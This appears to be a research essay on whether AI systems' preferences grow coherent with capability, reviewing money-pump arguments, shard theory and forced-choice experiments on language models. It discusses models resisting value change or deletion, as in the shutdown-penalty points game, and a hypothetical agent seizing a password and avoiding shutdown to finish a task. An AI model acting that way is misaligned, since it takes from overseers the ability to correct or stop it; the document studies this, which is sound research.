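Grace herself raised a puzzle about the condition that an agent takes a loss as a reason to change its preferences. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will pay $2 for an apple, then sell the apple for $1. If it starts with $30 and repeats this 29 times, it has $1 left. Since it was indifferent to each swap, it could conclude that $30 and $1 are worth the same, and so is anything else it would trade for money. It seems to have as much reason to become less coherent in this way as to decide that the loss was a mistake and become more coherent. Grace observed that people don't behave like this, and asked why.

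On one account, inconsistent preferences arise because each comparison draws attention to a different feature. Someone may prefer five lovely plates plus ten ugly ones to the five lovely plates alone, because spares are useful. They may also prefer five decent plates to the mixed set, because the average quality is higher, and five lovely plates to five decent ones. If a shopkeeper charges 25 cents a swap, then after three swaps they can compare what they have with what they started with. They have the same plates and 75 cents less, which none of their preferences favours. That gives them a reason to stop paying for swaps, though it doesn't show which preference to drop.

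This works for an agent that remembers the start of the cycle of trades and cares about what it ends up with rather than the fun of swapping, but neither trait is guaranteed. *One path to coherence* points out that an agent with cyclic preferences could keep all three by making each one conditional on the choice it faces. It would then be coherent about its own responses and would keep losing money without minding.

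*One path to coherence* also gives the better answer to Grace, which doesn't require the agent to have a reason to become coherent. In a population of inconsistent agents, those that happen to resolve their conflicts in ways that preserve resources will survive more often or control more of the environment. This selection gives the pressure toward coherence a direction, but the pressure is only as strong as the competition between agents.

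### Four pressures

**Exploitation by others.** *Agency and Coherence* argues that an environment without other agents exploits incoherence only by accident, while coherent agents look for incoherent ones to exploit. It also notes that machine learning models mostly train alone, so they face less pressure toward coherence than they would among other agents. More training against opponents who bargain and cheat would increase that pressure. Even then, an agent could protect itself without changing its preferences by learning to keep a record of its trades and refusing to pay to return to where it started. Grace thought competition would probably make systems consistent in how they value the resources they need to survive. That is a narrower result than coherent final values, though resources are the concern in premise 3.

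Reinforcement learning on long tasks rewards a model for how an attempt turns out, which heavily penalizes losing track of its aim. If an agent has a 1% chance of losing track at each step, it gets through a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. To finish the 500-step task half the time, it has to get the chance down to about 0.14% a step. But the reward is the same whether the agent cares about the result, cares about the score or is simply good at following instructions, so the direct effect of the training is on competence.

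Training might indirectly make a model's final values more coherent. Ngo's *Value systematization* describes how an agent can come to represent its old values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. For example, a utilitarian starts with ordinary moral intuitions and ends up caring mainly about total welfare. Neural networks have a known bias toward simple solutions, so training might change a model's values in a similar way. A model that values emotional connection with users and appearing trustworthy might come to value influence over people, while one that values obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would have wanted in some idealised setting. Both changes would make the model's values more coherent, but only the first is alarming.

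There are several reasons to doubt that the push toward coherence is strong. Ngo notes that people systematise their moral views but rarely their taste in food. He expects early general systems to keep their existing values more than people do, because large networks have less need to compress. He also describes an opposite process, in which a model that values acquiring resources comes to value only money if money is the only resource available in training. He calls the whole idea very speculative.

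Commercial demand puts strong, direct pressure on developers to reduce framing sensitivity. A company that pays for an agent to process invoices wants it to treat the same invoice the same way however the supplier worded it, and will notice if it doesn't. But the same model also has to serve a rival company with different priorities and a novelist who wants a different plot each time. Customers therefore want a model that carries out their aims consistently, and would consider it defective if it applied its own ranking of outcomes to every job.

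Grace illustrates this pressure with an agent that pays $15 for a red ball on Tuesdays on behalf of an owner who refuses to pay $13. The agent's preferences may be coherent, since it can value red balls more on Tuesdays, but the owner will still change them. The pressure is toward agreement with the owner, so it produces coherence only if the owner is coherent.

**Self-correction and self-modification** are the only pressures that would act directly on final values. A model could reason about how its values trade off in a new situation, and later training could build the conclusion into it. A more capable model could edit its own preferences or those of a successor.

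One critic of *Value systematization* asked why a mind that values X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to value some simpler W that roughly generates them, when it could use W as a shortcut and keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. Ngo replied that unsystematised values often give no answer when they conflict, or don't settle what counts as lying, and that a capable mind will tend to fix the parts of its thinking that don't make sense. Another reader asked why the mind shouldn't just follow whichever value feels stronger at the moment, as people often do. That objection seems hard to answer without assuming the mind already has some preference for consistency.

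Researchers could test all four pressures, and the results below would move the argument one way or the other.

| Pressure | Would raise belief that it reaches final values | Would lower it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploitation | Models that train against cheating traders become harder to pump over goods they never saw in training | They refuse the familiar trades and still fall for new ones |
| Reinforcement learning | As training on long tasks continues, answers to unrelated preference questions become steadier under rewording | Agents get steadier at tasks while those answers stay as changeable as before |
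| Commercial demand | Buyers pay for models that hold one set of priorities across customers | Buyers want priorities that a line of instructions can reset |
| Self-correction | A model that sees its own contradictions resolves them the same way in many separate runs, and the resolution lasts | It resolves them differently each time, or only when told to |

### The case against strong coherence

All of this assumes that minds can be more or less coherent and that they become more coherent as they become more capable. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues that the extreme case, strong coherence, is the wrong way to picture minds. A strongly coherent system has final goals that never change, and it picks whatever action best serves one fixed utility function over states of the world. The essay claims that no known animal, including humans, works like this, and that deep learning seems unlikely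 to produce anything that does.

The alternative is shard theory, proposed by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. It treats values as influences on decisions, strengthened by past rewards and activated by particular contexts. On this account, someone can be brave at work and timid at parties without having made an error, and no hidden master value produces both behaviours.

Evolution is the essay's main evidence. Natural selection favoured a single quantity, reproductive success, but it produced animals that value play, friendship, love and safety for their own sake, each of which had helped their ancestors to reproduce. The essay suggests that trained networks will similarly run whatever computations went along with high scores in the past.

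This is a good argument against expecting a single goal that matches the training signal, but a weaker one against expecting a trend toward coherence. One reply to *Is “Strong Coherence” Anti-Natural?* was that humans seem more coherent than other animals, and that once part of a mind is coherent it can prevail over the rest. The comparison with animals depends heavily on what "coherent" means. Choice experiments have found that many animals come closer to the axioms of expected utility than people do, perhaps because an animal with simple preferences has fewer ways to contradict itself. But no other animal can carry out a plan as long as spending ten years building a cathedral. More capable agents may violate the axioms more often and also pursue plans for longer.

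Language models raise a different difficulty, because a system that learns only to predict text may already be coherent without having goals in the world. *One path to coherence* describes an ideal predictor that is indifferent to what happens in the world and whose only preference is for giving the right continuation of each input. Such a system can predict a miser and then a spendthrift without contradicting itself. The easiest way for it to become more coherent is to become a better predictor, because a stable goal in the world would conflict with its many existing habits of response. Pressure toward coherence could therefore leave a model like this as sensitive to framing as before.

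But developers also train models with reinforcement learning, which gives sparser guidance than text prediction and so leaves more room for the result to vary. They then put the model inside a program that keeps notes, retries failures and checks progress. *One path to coherence* concedes that selection could act on that outer program even if the model inside remained indifferent to the world. Researchers would then need to look for coherence in the whole running system.

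*Contra "Strong Coherence"* is presented as low-confidence speculation. It asks proponents of strong coherence for demonstrations that systems become more coherent with longer training or greater scale, studies of which environments select for coherence, and examinations of the internals of game-playing systems such as AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. These requests are reasonable, and proponents should be able to predict what such tests would find.

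### What long work requires

The usual reply is that developers are building systems to do work that takes days or weeks, which an agent can't do if it keeps changing its mind. An agent that moves a database to a new server on Monday and moves it back on Tuesday has done nothing useful, however well it did each task. On this view, it matters little whether larger models become coherent on their own. If they don't, engineers will make them coherent, because the product fails otherwise.

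Capable systems do seem to be pushed toward coherence, but this doesn't show that they become strongly coherent. "Coherence" can mean having a single simple aim, or it can mean that the parts of a system don't work against each other. Google was easier to describe as having a single aim when it had ten employees, but it is vastly more capable now. It has many aims, some barely related, and enough coordination that its departments mostly don't undo each other's work. Long tasks require the second kind of coherence, but the worker doesn't need to rank every possible outcome or keep the same ranking from week to week.

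A comment on *Contra “Strong Coherence”* tries to reconcile the two sides. Its writer expects goal-directed AI agents with context-dependent values. Such agents would fix the conflicts between their values that they notice and care about, but they wouldn't want to become utility maximisers across the board, since that would mean giving up things they currently value. The essay's author asked readers whether they would take a pill that turned them into an expected utility maximiser, and answered no. Another participant asked a harder question, whether people would take a pill that made them a *bit* more coherent. Plenty of people would, and many small doses might add up to a change that no single dose would produce.

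Agents with malleable values might also build something more coherent than themselves. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* responds that people don't know how to design a competent maximiser and can only find minds by training. The counterargument is that someone could wrap any capable mind in a loop that asks it for plans, scores each against a fixed goal and carries out the best. This would be inefficient, and a bad idea for most goals, but nothing obvious rules it out. The loop would then supply the coherence, even if the model inside still contradicted itself on surveys.

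### A goal for one episode

An AI agent may not need lasting values to be dangerous. Suppose an agent has to complete a software migration by midnight and lacks a password. During that run, it has a goal, which gives it reason to get the password by whatever means will work and to avoid being switched off before it finishes. This is the danger Bostrom describes, and it doesn't depend on whether the agent would state consistent preferences the next day.

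The short horizon limits the harm. An agent whose goal ends at midnight has little reason to gather power that pays off next year, or to protect the values of its successors. How much harm it can do depends on the length of the run, the access it has and whether the damage is reversible. Many runs could together do more harm if they shared an aim. They might get one from common instructions or from files left by earlier runs, even if the model has no final value of its own.

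Inconsistency between runs changes the kind of risk more than the amount. If each of 10,000 runs has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of adopting a harmful aim, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. A perfectly consistent model with the same risk per run would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of adopting the aim in every run, and would otherwise never adopt it. The expected number of harmful runs is one in both cases. The inconsistent model is far more dangerous if one harmful run is enough to cause a disaster, while the consistent model is far more dangerous if a disaster takes thousands of copies working together.

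Capability could also make up for inconsistency within a longer effort. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, which responds to the idea that smarter systems behave less coherently, does not treat an incoherent superintelligence as reassuring. Suppose a system spends 70% of its effort pushing for some outcome and 30% pushing against it. Its net push is 40% of its effort, so with five times the resources of a perfectly consistent opponent, it still pushes twice as hard. At 50–50 the net push is zero, however capable the system is. Inconsistency therefore protects people only when the opposing efforts nearly cancel out, and only from the outcome being pursued, not from side effects. A system that builds a dam one year and demolishes it the next has no net effect on the number of dams, but it still floods the valley.

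## Forced-choice experiments: orderly preferences, and what rewording does to them

If Premise 1 is right, preferences should become more orderly as systems become more capable. Researchers can already test a version of this by giving small and large language models the same choices, but their results conflict. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) reported that stated preferences have a clear order, which improves with scale. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) rewrote some of the same outcomes in milder and stronger versions and tested newer models on them. They found contradictions in about four in ten sets of answers and no clear improvement with size. Much of the disagreement comes from how strictly each team scored the answers.

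### Evidence of an order

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a set of 500 that ranged from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike that devastates Earth. (Ajayi and colleagues, who reused the outcomes, count 510.) The algorithm that picked the pairs favoured outcomes that had similar fitted utilities and had been compared few times so far. By default, it selected about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs. Each model answered every selected pair 20 times, ten in each order, for a total of about 180,000 one-letter answers.

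In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a program that picks A or B by coin flip.

| Measure | Coin-flipping program | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Accuracy on pairs the fit never used | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Log probability of a preference cycle | −0.484 | −1.61 |

Confidence is the majority's share of the answers, so a model that picks the kayak 18 times out of 20 has a confidence of 90% on that pair. Twenty fair coin flips split on average about 11.8 to 8.2, or 58.8%, so the coin-flipper's first figure is what chance predicts. The main result is in the accuracy row. The fitted utilities correctly predicted which option GPT-4o picks more often for 92% of the new pairs.

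The cycle figures are harder to interpret. Three options have eight possible patterns of pairwise winners, two of which are cycles, so random choices should produce a cycle in 25% of triples. The table gives 33% for random choices and 2.5% for GPT-4o if its logarithms are base 10, or 62% and 20% if they are natural logarithms. Base 10 comes closer to the expected 25%, so GPT-4o's choices probably form a cycle in about 2.5% of triples. That is still rare, but it doesn't fit well with the same paper's claim that cycles drop below 1% in the largest models.

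Mazeika and colleagues treat rising confidence as a sign that preferences are becoming complete, though they concede that a decisive model's preferences could be arranged at random. But confidence doesn't really measure completeness, because an agent that values a mug and a kayak equally has complete preferences and would still split its answers between them.

The evidence on scale is a correlation of 0.756 between models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with questions from school to professional level, and the accuracy of their fitted utilities. The smallest models in the sample have around a billion parameters or fewer, so the trend partly reflects differences in how well models follow instructions. The exam and the survey also both require a single-letter answer, so a small model that handles lettered options badly will lose marks on the exam and look incoherent in the survey.

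The test of expected utility used lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. If a model's utilities for $100 and for nothing are 0.8 and −0.4, the lottery should get 0.2. The average gap between this prediction and the model's utility for the lottery shrinks as models' exam scores rise, with a correlation of −0.874. For lotteries that gave no probabilities, the team compared a model's utility for an outcome such as "a Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" with its utilities for individual candidates winning, weighted by each candidate's chance of winning. The correlation was weaker, at −0.676.

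This result is better than it may look, because the Thurstonian fit gets its scale from how consistently a model chooses between outcomes, and that scale need not predict attitudes to risk. But a model could also do fairly well on the test by rating every gamble between a good outcome and a bad one as middling, since that rating will usually be near the average.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some states as means to others. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two possible endings. One starting state might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20%. In larger models, the utilities of the starting states were closer to those implied by the utilities and probabilities of the endings. The fit was much worse when the team used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. This part of the paper is closest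 to premise 3, since instrumental convergence requires valuing states for what they lead to.

The team also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity. The probes did little better than chance on a one-billion-parameter Llama model but came close to the accuracy of the fitted utilities on a 70-billion-parameter one. So larger models represent something like how good an outcome is. But a system that predicts human writing would need that information whether or not it wants anything.

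### What the fitted utilities contain

The finding that drew the most attention was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for one atheist's. No single answer contains these figures. The team asked about different numbers of lives and fitted a curve for each group,

U(N) = a·ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives. To find the exchange rate, set the utility of N American lives equal to that of one Japanese life. If the two curves have the same slope a, then

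N = exp( (b_Japan − b_US) / a ).

If a is 0.3 and the two values of b differ by 0.69, N is about ten. With variances of 0.5, the Thurstonian formula turns the same gap of 0.69 into a 75% chance of picking one Japanese life over one American life. The exponential therefore turns a three-to-one preference in the answers into a ten-to-one exchange rate between lives. The rate also grows as a shrinks, and a small a just means that the model barely responds to the number of lives, a failing people have too.

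In the rerun by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4o chose "No preference" whenever it could and favoured some countries when it couldn't. They ran each pair of countries in both directions, three times, at the temperature Mazeika and colleagues had used. They averaged simple ratings instead of fitting curves, and the hierarchy still appeared. The unequal answers therefore replicate, but the rerun doesn't support reading them as "deeply ingrained biases". Mazeika and colleagues had expected something like this, and wrote that the model may deny such a preference if someone asks outright. On their view, the neutral answer is politeness and the forced choice reveals the model's real preference. A neutral answer in 100% of comparisons does look like a trained response, but the forced answers may be trained too, and we can't tell from either experiment which of the two the model would act on.

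The political results are less often quoted and may matter more here. Across 150 proposed US policies, different models have similar utilities, which lean left. For reference points, the team had Llama 3.3 70B answer as named politicians by putting a line such as "You are Joe Biden" before the question. The utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlate at 0.98, but changing that line from Sanders to Donald Trump produced nearly unrelated utilities, with a correlation of 0.13.

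Another result counts against the paper's own theme. Asked to choose between $1,000 now and larger sums 1 to 60 months away, GPT-4o discounted the future hyperbolically, as people tend to, and larger models fit this pattern better than smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign that models give weight to the long term, but hyperbolic discounting is a standard example of inconsistency over time. If a sum t months away is worth 1/(1 + 0.2t) of its face value, $1,100 in a month is worth about $917 today, so the agent takes $1,000 now. If both dates are a year later, the $1,000 is worth $294 today and the $1,100 is worth $306, so the agent prefers to wait. When the year is up, it will prefer the $1,000 again, and a trader could charge it for both switches. An exponential discounter never reverses its preference this way. On this measure, larger models are more vulnerable to money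 pumps, though the team dropped models whose answers gave no consistent curve, which may make the trend look stronger than it is.

The larger the model, the lower it rated outcomes that would give an AI coercive power. Models moderately favored non-coercive power, and this preference did not change with model size.

To test resistance to value change, Mazeika and colleagues took pairs of outcomes the model had ranked and, for each pair, wrote a new outcome describing a future in which the model's preference has flipped. The severity of a flip is the gap between the two outcomes' utilities, so flipping a preference between a mug and a kayak is mild, while flipping one between saving a child and receiving a mug is severe. They then fitted utilities to the flips and correlated them with severity. This correlation was lower in larger models, meaning that larger models were more averse to severe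 flips than to mild ones. The researchers call this declining corrigibility, but add that it doesn't show models actively resisting intervention.

Part of the decline could come from the measurement. If a small model's fitted utilities are mostly noise, its correlation will be near zero whatever its attitude to being changed. As the noise falls with scale, an aversion of constant strength would show up more clearly. The paper also contains evidence that stated aversion gives little protection against retraining. Training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,000 choices by a simulated citizens' assembly raised its agreement with the assembly on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%.

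### Changing the wording

Doubts about survey answers from language models predate this dispute. Khan and colleagues build on *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) by Paul Röttger and colleagues, which showed that small changes in phrasing can shift a model's answers by more than the differences between preferences that a researcher is trying to measure.

Khan and colleagues found that such shifts often exceed the standard deviation between countries, 0.114, but this is less dramatic than it sounds. On a four-point scale normalised to 0–1, each step is worth 0.333, so an average shift of 0.114 means that about one answer in three moves by one step. Country averages are close together because each pools many people who disagree. A shift of this size defeats the claim that a model thinks like a German and unlike a Brazilian, but it hardly matters to the claim that a model would rather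 see poverty fall than receive a mug.

Their hiring experiment produced larger shifts. GPT-4o rewrote 100 cover letters for each of six cultural dimensions, once in each of two opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The five models then rated the pairs while the researchers varied the rating method. For long-term orientation, switching between side-by-side and separate ratings had an effect of 0.05, and changing the number of points on the scale had an effect of 0.07. Changing the model's assigned role had an effect of 0.37, and telling it to explain its reasoning before rating had an effect of 0.77. The formulas differ slightly between tests, so the ordering is rough, but it suggests that the ratings are fairly stable under trivial changes and much less stable under changes that affect how the models reason about the task. Asking for reasoning made a significant difference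 on three of the six dimensions.

Khan and colleagues also told models to answer as people from particular countries. The distance between the models' answers and human ones was 6.14 times the typical distance between humans of different countries, and still 1.94 times after the team optimised the prompt. Assigning a role therefore changes a model's answers but doesn't make them much like those of the people it is told to imitate.

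Mazeika and colleagues had run their own robustness checks and reached the opposite conclusion. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, changed the phrasing and the option labels, and placed the questions inside software engineering logs. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes.

High correlations and frequent flips can occur together, though. Suppose utilities vary across outcomes with a standard deviation of 1, and each new wording shifts every outcome's utility at random with a standard deviation of 0.2. Two wordings will then give rankings that correlate at about 0.96. But if two outcomes' true utilities differ by only 0.1, each wording puts them in the wrong order 36% of the time, so two wordings disagree about them 46% of the time. Rankings of a list that includes outcomes as different as an asteroid strike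 and a kayak will correlate well under almost any wording, but surveys of cultural opinion contain few differences that large.

Mazeika and colleagues found that when two options are close in value, GPT-4o tends to pick whichever is labelled A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet whichever is labelled B. They argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose, citing as evidence that the utilities fit better when they average over both orders. But averaging would also improve the fit if the model were simply biased toward one letter, since the bias cancels out. Such a bias would also explain why the effect shows up mainly on close pairs, because a small push toward A changes the choice only when the options are nearly level.

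### A ladder of better and worse versions

Ajayi and colleagues wanted a test that a model can't pass just by ranking a fixed list. If a model prefers one outcome to another, it should still do so after someone improves the outcome it prefers. The team turned outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list into ladders. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each outcome, so a ladder might run from a poor generator to an excellent one. Only 146 outcomes made it into ladders, because many don't come in degrees. For example, an AI either has a given legal right or doesn't. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each ladder ran from worse to better, and 100 passed all the checks.

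Each step of a ladder was compared with the same 30 statements, 20 times per pair, with ten in each order. That makes 4,200 questions per ladder and 420,000 per model. For each ladder and comparison statement, the seven win rates form a curve. Strict monotonicity is the share of a model's 3,000 curves that never dip. A single drop, such as from 0.50 to 0.48 at the fifth step, excludes a curve even if it rises at every other step.

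The measure averaged 59.5% over 16 model configurations, from 10.1% for the untuned base version of GLM-4.5 to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Looser measures gave much higher figures. Isotonic regression finds the curve that best fits the seven points without ever falling, and these fits had an average R² of 0.932, where 1 is perfect. The team also trained a statistical model on 80% of the data and used it to predict the rest from the step on the ladder and the comparison statement. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss, averaged 91.8%. Shuffling the steps, which left only the comparison statement to predict from, cut this to 66.4%.

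So models respond to how good an outcome is, and most curves go mostly upward. When models compare the steps of a ladder directly, they rank them with an average accuracy of 97.3%. GPT-5.4 without reasoning got 99.0% of those comparisons right, but 58.7% of its curves still had a dip. It can choose step five over step four, but also choose a third option over step five and step four over that third option.

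The most quoted result is the effect of reasoning, which depends heavily on the model. The trend column below gives the share of curves in which the Jonckheere–Terpstra test detected a reliable trend along the ladder.

| Model | Strict monotonicity, reasoning off → on | Curves with a reliable trend, off → on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
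| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% |

The gains of 17 to 33 points are all in the GPT-5.4 family. Elsewhere the change is small, and for GLM-4.5 it is negative. The share of curves with a reliable trend falls in all six rows. This is probably because reasoning makes some curves flat. A model that picks the comparison statement at every step has a curve of seven zeros, which never dips, so it passes. This needn't be a mistake, since even the best generator shouldn't be preferred to saving a child. But it means a model can raise its score by giving the same answer at every step of the ladder, and Opus 4.6, which had the best scores, also had notably flat average curves.

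### How much a dip means

Strict monotonicity looks vulnerable to chance. If two neighbouring steps both have a true win rate of one half, and the model answers 20 independent questions about each, the measured win rates will be equal in about 12.5% of samples and the higher step will score below the lower one in about 44%. If all seven steps have a true win rate of one half, only about 0.2% of curves will pass. A perfectly consistent model that answers close calls at random would therefore score very badly.

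But the ladder trials ran at temperature 0, where a model nearly always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Asking a question ten times then adds little to asking it once, and most win rates should be 0, one half or 1. Ajayi and colleagues do report rates near 0 or 1. Most dips are therefore real changes in the model's preferred answer, and the 44% figure doesn't apply to them.

Temperature 0 magnifies small differences. If the probability of choosing the ladder statement is 49% at one step, 52% at the next and 48% at the one after, the recorded win rates are 0, 1 and 0. The curve fails because of a four-point variation that a looser test would ignore. Temperature 0 also undermines the trend test, which treats the 20 trials as independent evidence. Rerunning the ladders at temperature 1 with more trials would distinguish large reversals from small ones, as would reading the word probabilities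 where developers expose them.

The 10.1% at the bottom of the range also reflects a different scoring method. It belongs to the base version of GLM-4.5, the only configuration that the team scored from its word probabilities. Probabilities hardly ever tie, so any tiny fall counts as a dip, and there are none of the flat stretches that let other models pass. The model's isotonic R² of 0.964 is still among the highest. Without this model, the average is 62.8% and the lowest score is GPT-5.4 Nano's 25.3%.

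The two headline results are also more compatible than they look, since a model can be orderly in 98% of triples and still fail 40% of curves. Seven steps make 21 pairs, and each pair forms a triple with the comparison statement. If 40.5% of curves fail and a typical failing curve has one reversed pair, then about 1.9% of triples are out of order. That is close to the 2.5% rate of cycles that the base-10 reading gives for GPT-4o. The comparison is rough, because a failing curve may contain several reversed pairs, and a dip from 1 to one half isn't a full cycle.

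Ajayi and colleagues also break down the results by subject. Monotonicity was lowest for personal freedom and religion and highest for life and species, where it reached 89% with reasoning on. They suggest that models faithfully reproduce the disagreements in their training data, which makes their preferences less coherent on contested subjects. This is plausible and would fit the cover letters, but there is little data to support it, since only one of their 100 ladders covers religion, three cover personal freedom and four cover life and species.

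### Trading points against shutdown

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) used a different kind of forced choice, with stated consequences for the model itself. Eight models played a game in which they picked 1, 2 or 3 and scored that many points. Picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion, less computing power or more human oversight, with a severity from 0 to 10. In one version there was no penalty, and picking 2 earned free time. The team ran each severity 50 times. A model that cares about shutdown should stop picking 3 once the threat is severe enough, and should not return to 3 as the threat gets worse.

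Of the 48 combinations of model and penalty or reward, 23 showed a statistically significant response to severity. Only five (10.4%, as the abstract reports) met the team's standard for meaningful coherence. The introduction's figure of 8.3% covers only one of the two categories that make up the five. Another 17 combinations showed weak trade-offs and 26 showed none.

The cases that passed differ considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up points smoothly as restrictions on its capabilities got worse. Claude Opus 4.1 ignored almost everything except deletion, which it avoided at any severity above zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the risk of deletion up to severity 4 and refused it from 5.

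The 26 combinations without a trade-off don't support Mikaelson and colleagues' conclusion that current systems lack unified preferences. The prompt sets the model the goal of maximising its points, and a model that always picks 3 has complete and transitive preferences in which shutdown in a game counts for nothing. Many of the 17 weak cases failed on the same kind of technicality as the ladders. How often GPT-4o chose 3 varied by 90 percentage points as capability restrictions got worse, but the team classed this very large effect as unstable, and therefore weak, because the curve did not move smoothly and steadily in one direction.

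They also added a line saying that the current round was the last. If models avoided shutdown only to keep scoring in later rounds, they should not have avoided it when told this. The responses didn't match that prediction in any simple way, which counts against reading the choices as a strategy for earning points.

### Inconsistent or incomplete?

Suppose three models each split their pooled answers evenly between a kayak and a cloud storage account. One values them equally, another has a preference gap and picks arbitrarily, and the third wants whichever it reads about first. Forced choice records 50% for all three, though only the third has conflicting preferences. The format omits the tests that would distinguish them, such as slightly improving one option or charging a fee to switch.

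The ladder design comes closest to supplying these, because each step up the ladder improves the same option, but its results are still ambiguous. Suppose there is a dip where the model picks step four over the kayak and the kayak over step five. Ajayi and colleagues call this intransitive, because the model also prefers step five to step four. But if the model has a gap between the kayak and both steps, only the choice between the steps expresses a preference, and the other two are arbitrary. The person with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album could make the same pattern of choices without contradiction if forced to answer each time.

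The win rates near 0 and 1 make arbitrary picking somewhat less likely, because a model that always chose the letter A would get a rate of one half after the team pooled both orders. But something in an option's text could tip an arbitrary choice the same way in either position. The length of a curve's middle section would help distinguish indifference from a preference gap. If a model is indifferent at one step, a single step up should settle the choice. A gap should last several steps, with all the dips inside it. If dips occur all over the ladder, including between options that are far apart, the inconsistency is real. The data to check this already exist.

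This ambiguity matters for the objection from rewording because, if models' flips come mostly from gaps, they are weak evidence that models are irrational and better evidence that models have no preference about many things. For premise 3, having no preference about kayaks is harmless, and having none about shutdown would be welcome.

### Does order rise with scale?

Mazeika and colleagues are right that larger models give steadier, more predictable answers across the range they tested, from models of around a billion parameters up to GPT-4o. The ladder study found the same pattern on its easiest measure, direct comparisons between steps. Ministral, with three billion parameters, scored 90.8%, Llama 3.1, with eight billion, scored 95.9%, and GPT-5.4 scored at least 99%.

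The trend disappears on strict monotonicity. GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% without reasoning and 58.6% with it, while the smaller Mini scored 54.1% and 74.3%, respectively. The eight-billion-parameter Llama scored 60.0% without reasoning, about the same as GPT-5.4 with it. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, might make the small model more coherent than its teacher. But six of the 16 configurations come from the GPT-5.4 family, so an oddity of that family could produce much of the pattern.

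The points game shows no clear trend either. GPT-4o responded significantly to all six penalties and rewards, but its successor GPT-5 responded significantly to only three. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro responded significantly to none, and Gemini 2.5 Pro to all six.

Coherence seems to rise with scale until models reliably rank things that differ a lot, but there is no good evidence that it keeps rising for close calls. This supports premise 1 less than Mazeika and colleagues claim, but also doesn't refute it as strongly as their critics claim. Part of the rise may not come from coherence pressure. As models grow, their utilities also become more similar across companies, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learn from overlapping text. A model could learn a shared human sense of which outcomes are good, just as it learns spelling, without resolving any conflict among its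 own wants.

### Noise, absence and context

Noise explains inconsistent answers best in the general survey. Utilities fitted to some answers predict 92% of others, barely change with temperature, and hold up when the questions are translated. This would not happen if models had no ranking. But the ranking is coarse and consists largely of preferences that nearly everyone shares.

The absence of a preference is the better explanation for close pairs and for some sensitive topics. GPT-4o's letter bias on close pairs and its uniform "No preference" answers about nationalities both suggest that the format produced some of the apparent values, perhaps including the most alarming ones. But this explanation doesn't fit every case. Opus 4.1 refuses any risk of deletion even though the prompt tells it to pick 3, which would look neutral.

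The large shifts come from context. Roles and instructions to reason moved the cover-letter ratings far more than changing the number of points on the scale did, and switching on reasoning changed GPT-5.4's ladder scores by 17 points or more. Averaging doesn't remove these shifts, because there is no reason to think a model's answers with and without reasoning are noisy measurements of the same ranking. Averaging Llama's answers as Sanders with its answers as Trump would give a tidy utility function that describes neither persona. If a ranking steers an agent, it will be the one active while the agent works, with its tools, instructions and reasoning in place, and a survey question about a kayak reproduces those conditions poorly.

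## Experiments on whether stated preferences guide behaviour

The argument for AI risk is about systems whose actions have consequences, but a model's answers in a preference survey have none. A model that picks a kayak over a cloud storage account, for example, doesn't receive the kayak. Both sides therefore need evidence linking what a model picks when asked to what it does when carrying out a task. Without that link, neither the coherence in Mazeika and colleagues' surveys nor the contradictions that Ajayi and colleagues found is strong evidence of what an agent will or won't pursue.

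Economists have long distinguished the preferences people report from the ones their choices reveal, because the two often differ. A model's revealed preferences are the ones its actions show when its choices have consequences within a task.

### Does answering count as acting?

An early forum dispute about *Utility Engineering* concerned whether stated preferences guide behaviour. One commenter objected that Mazeika and colleagues claimed that utility maximisation shapes AI outputs, but had only shown that models' answers to simple questions are fairly consistent. Consistent answers are necessary but not sufficient for utility maximisation.

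A defender pointed to an experiment in which models answered questions in their own words, such as which single painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The objector replied that this was still asking a model for its preferences. Better evidence would be an agent that behaves consistently with one utility function in very different environments, where its actions have at least slightly real consequences. The defender answered that the only way to make a language model act is to ask it which action to take.

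The program around an agent does keep prompting the model for its next step, but a request for the next step in fixing a database doesn't mention paintings or kayaks. The objector asks whether a model's ranking of such things affects its work when nobody asks about the ranking, and an experiment can test that.

### Offering a model what it ranks highly

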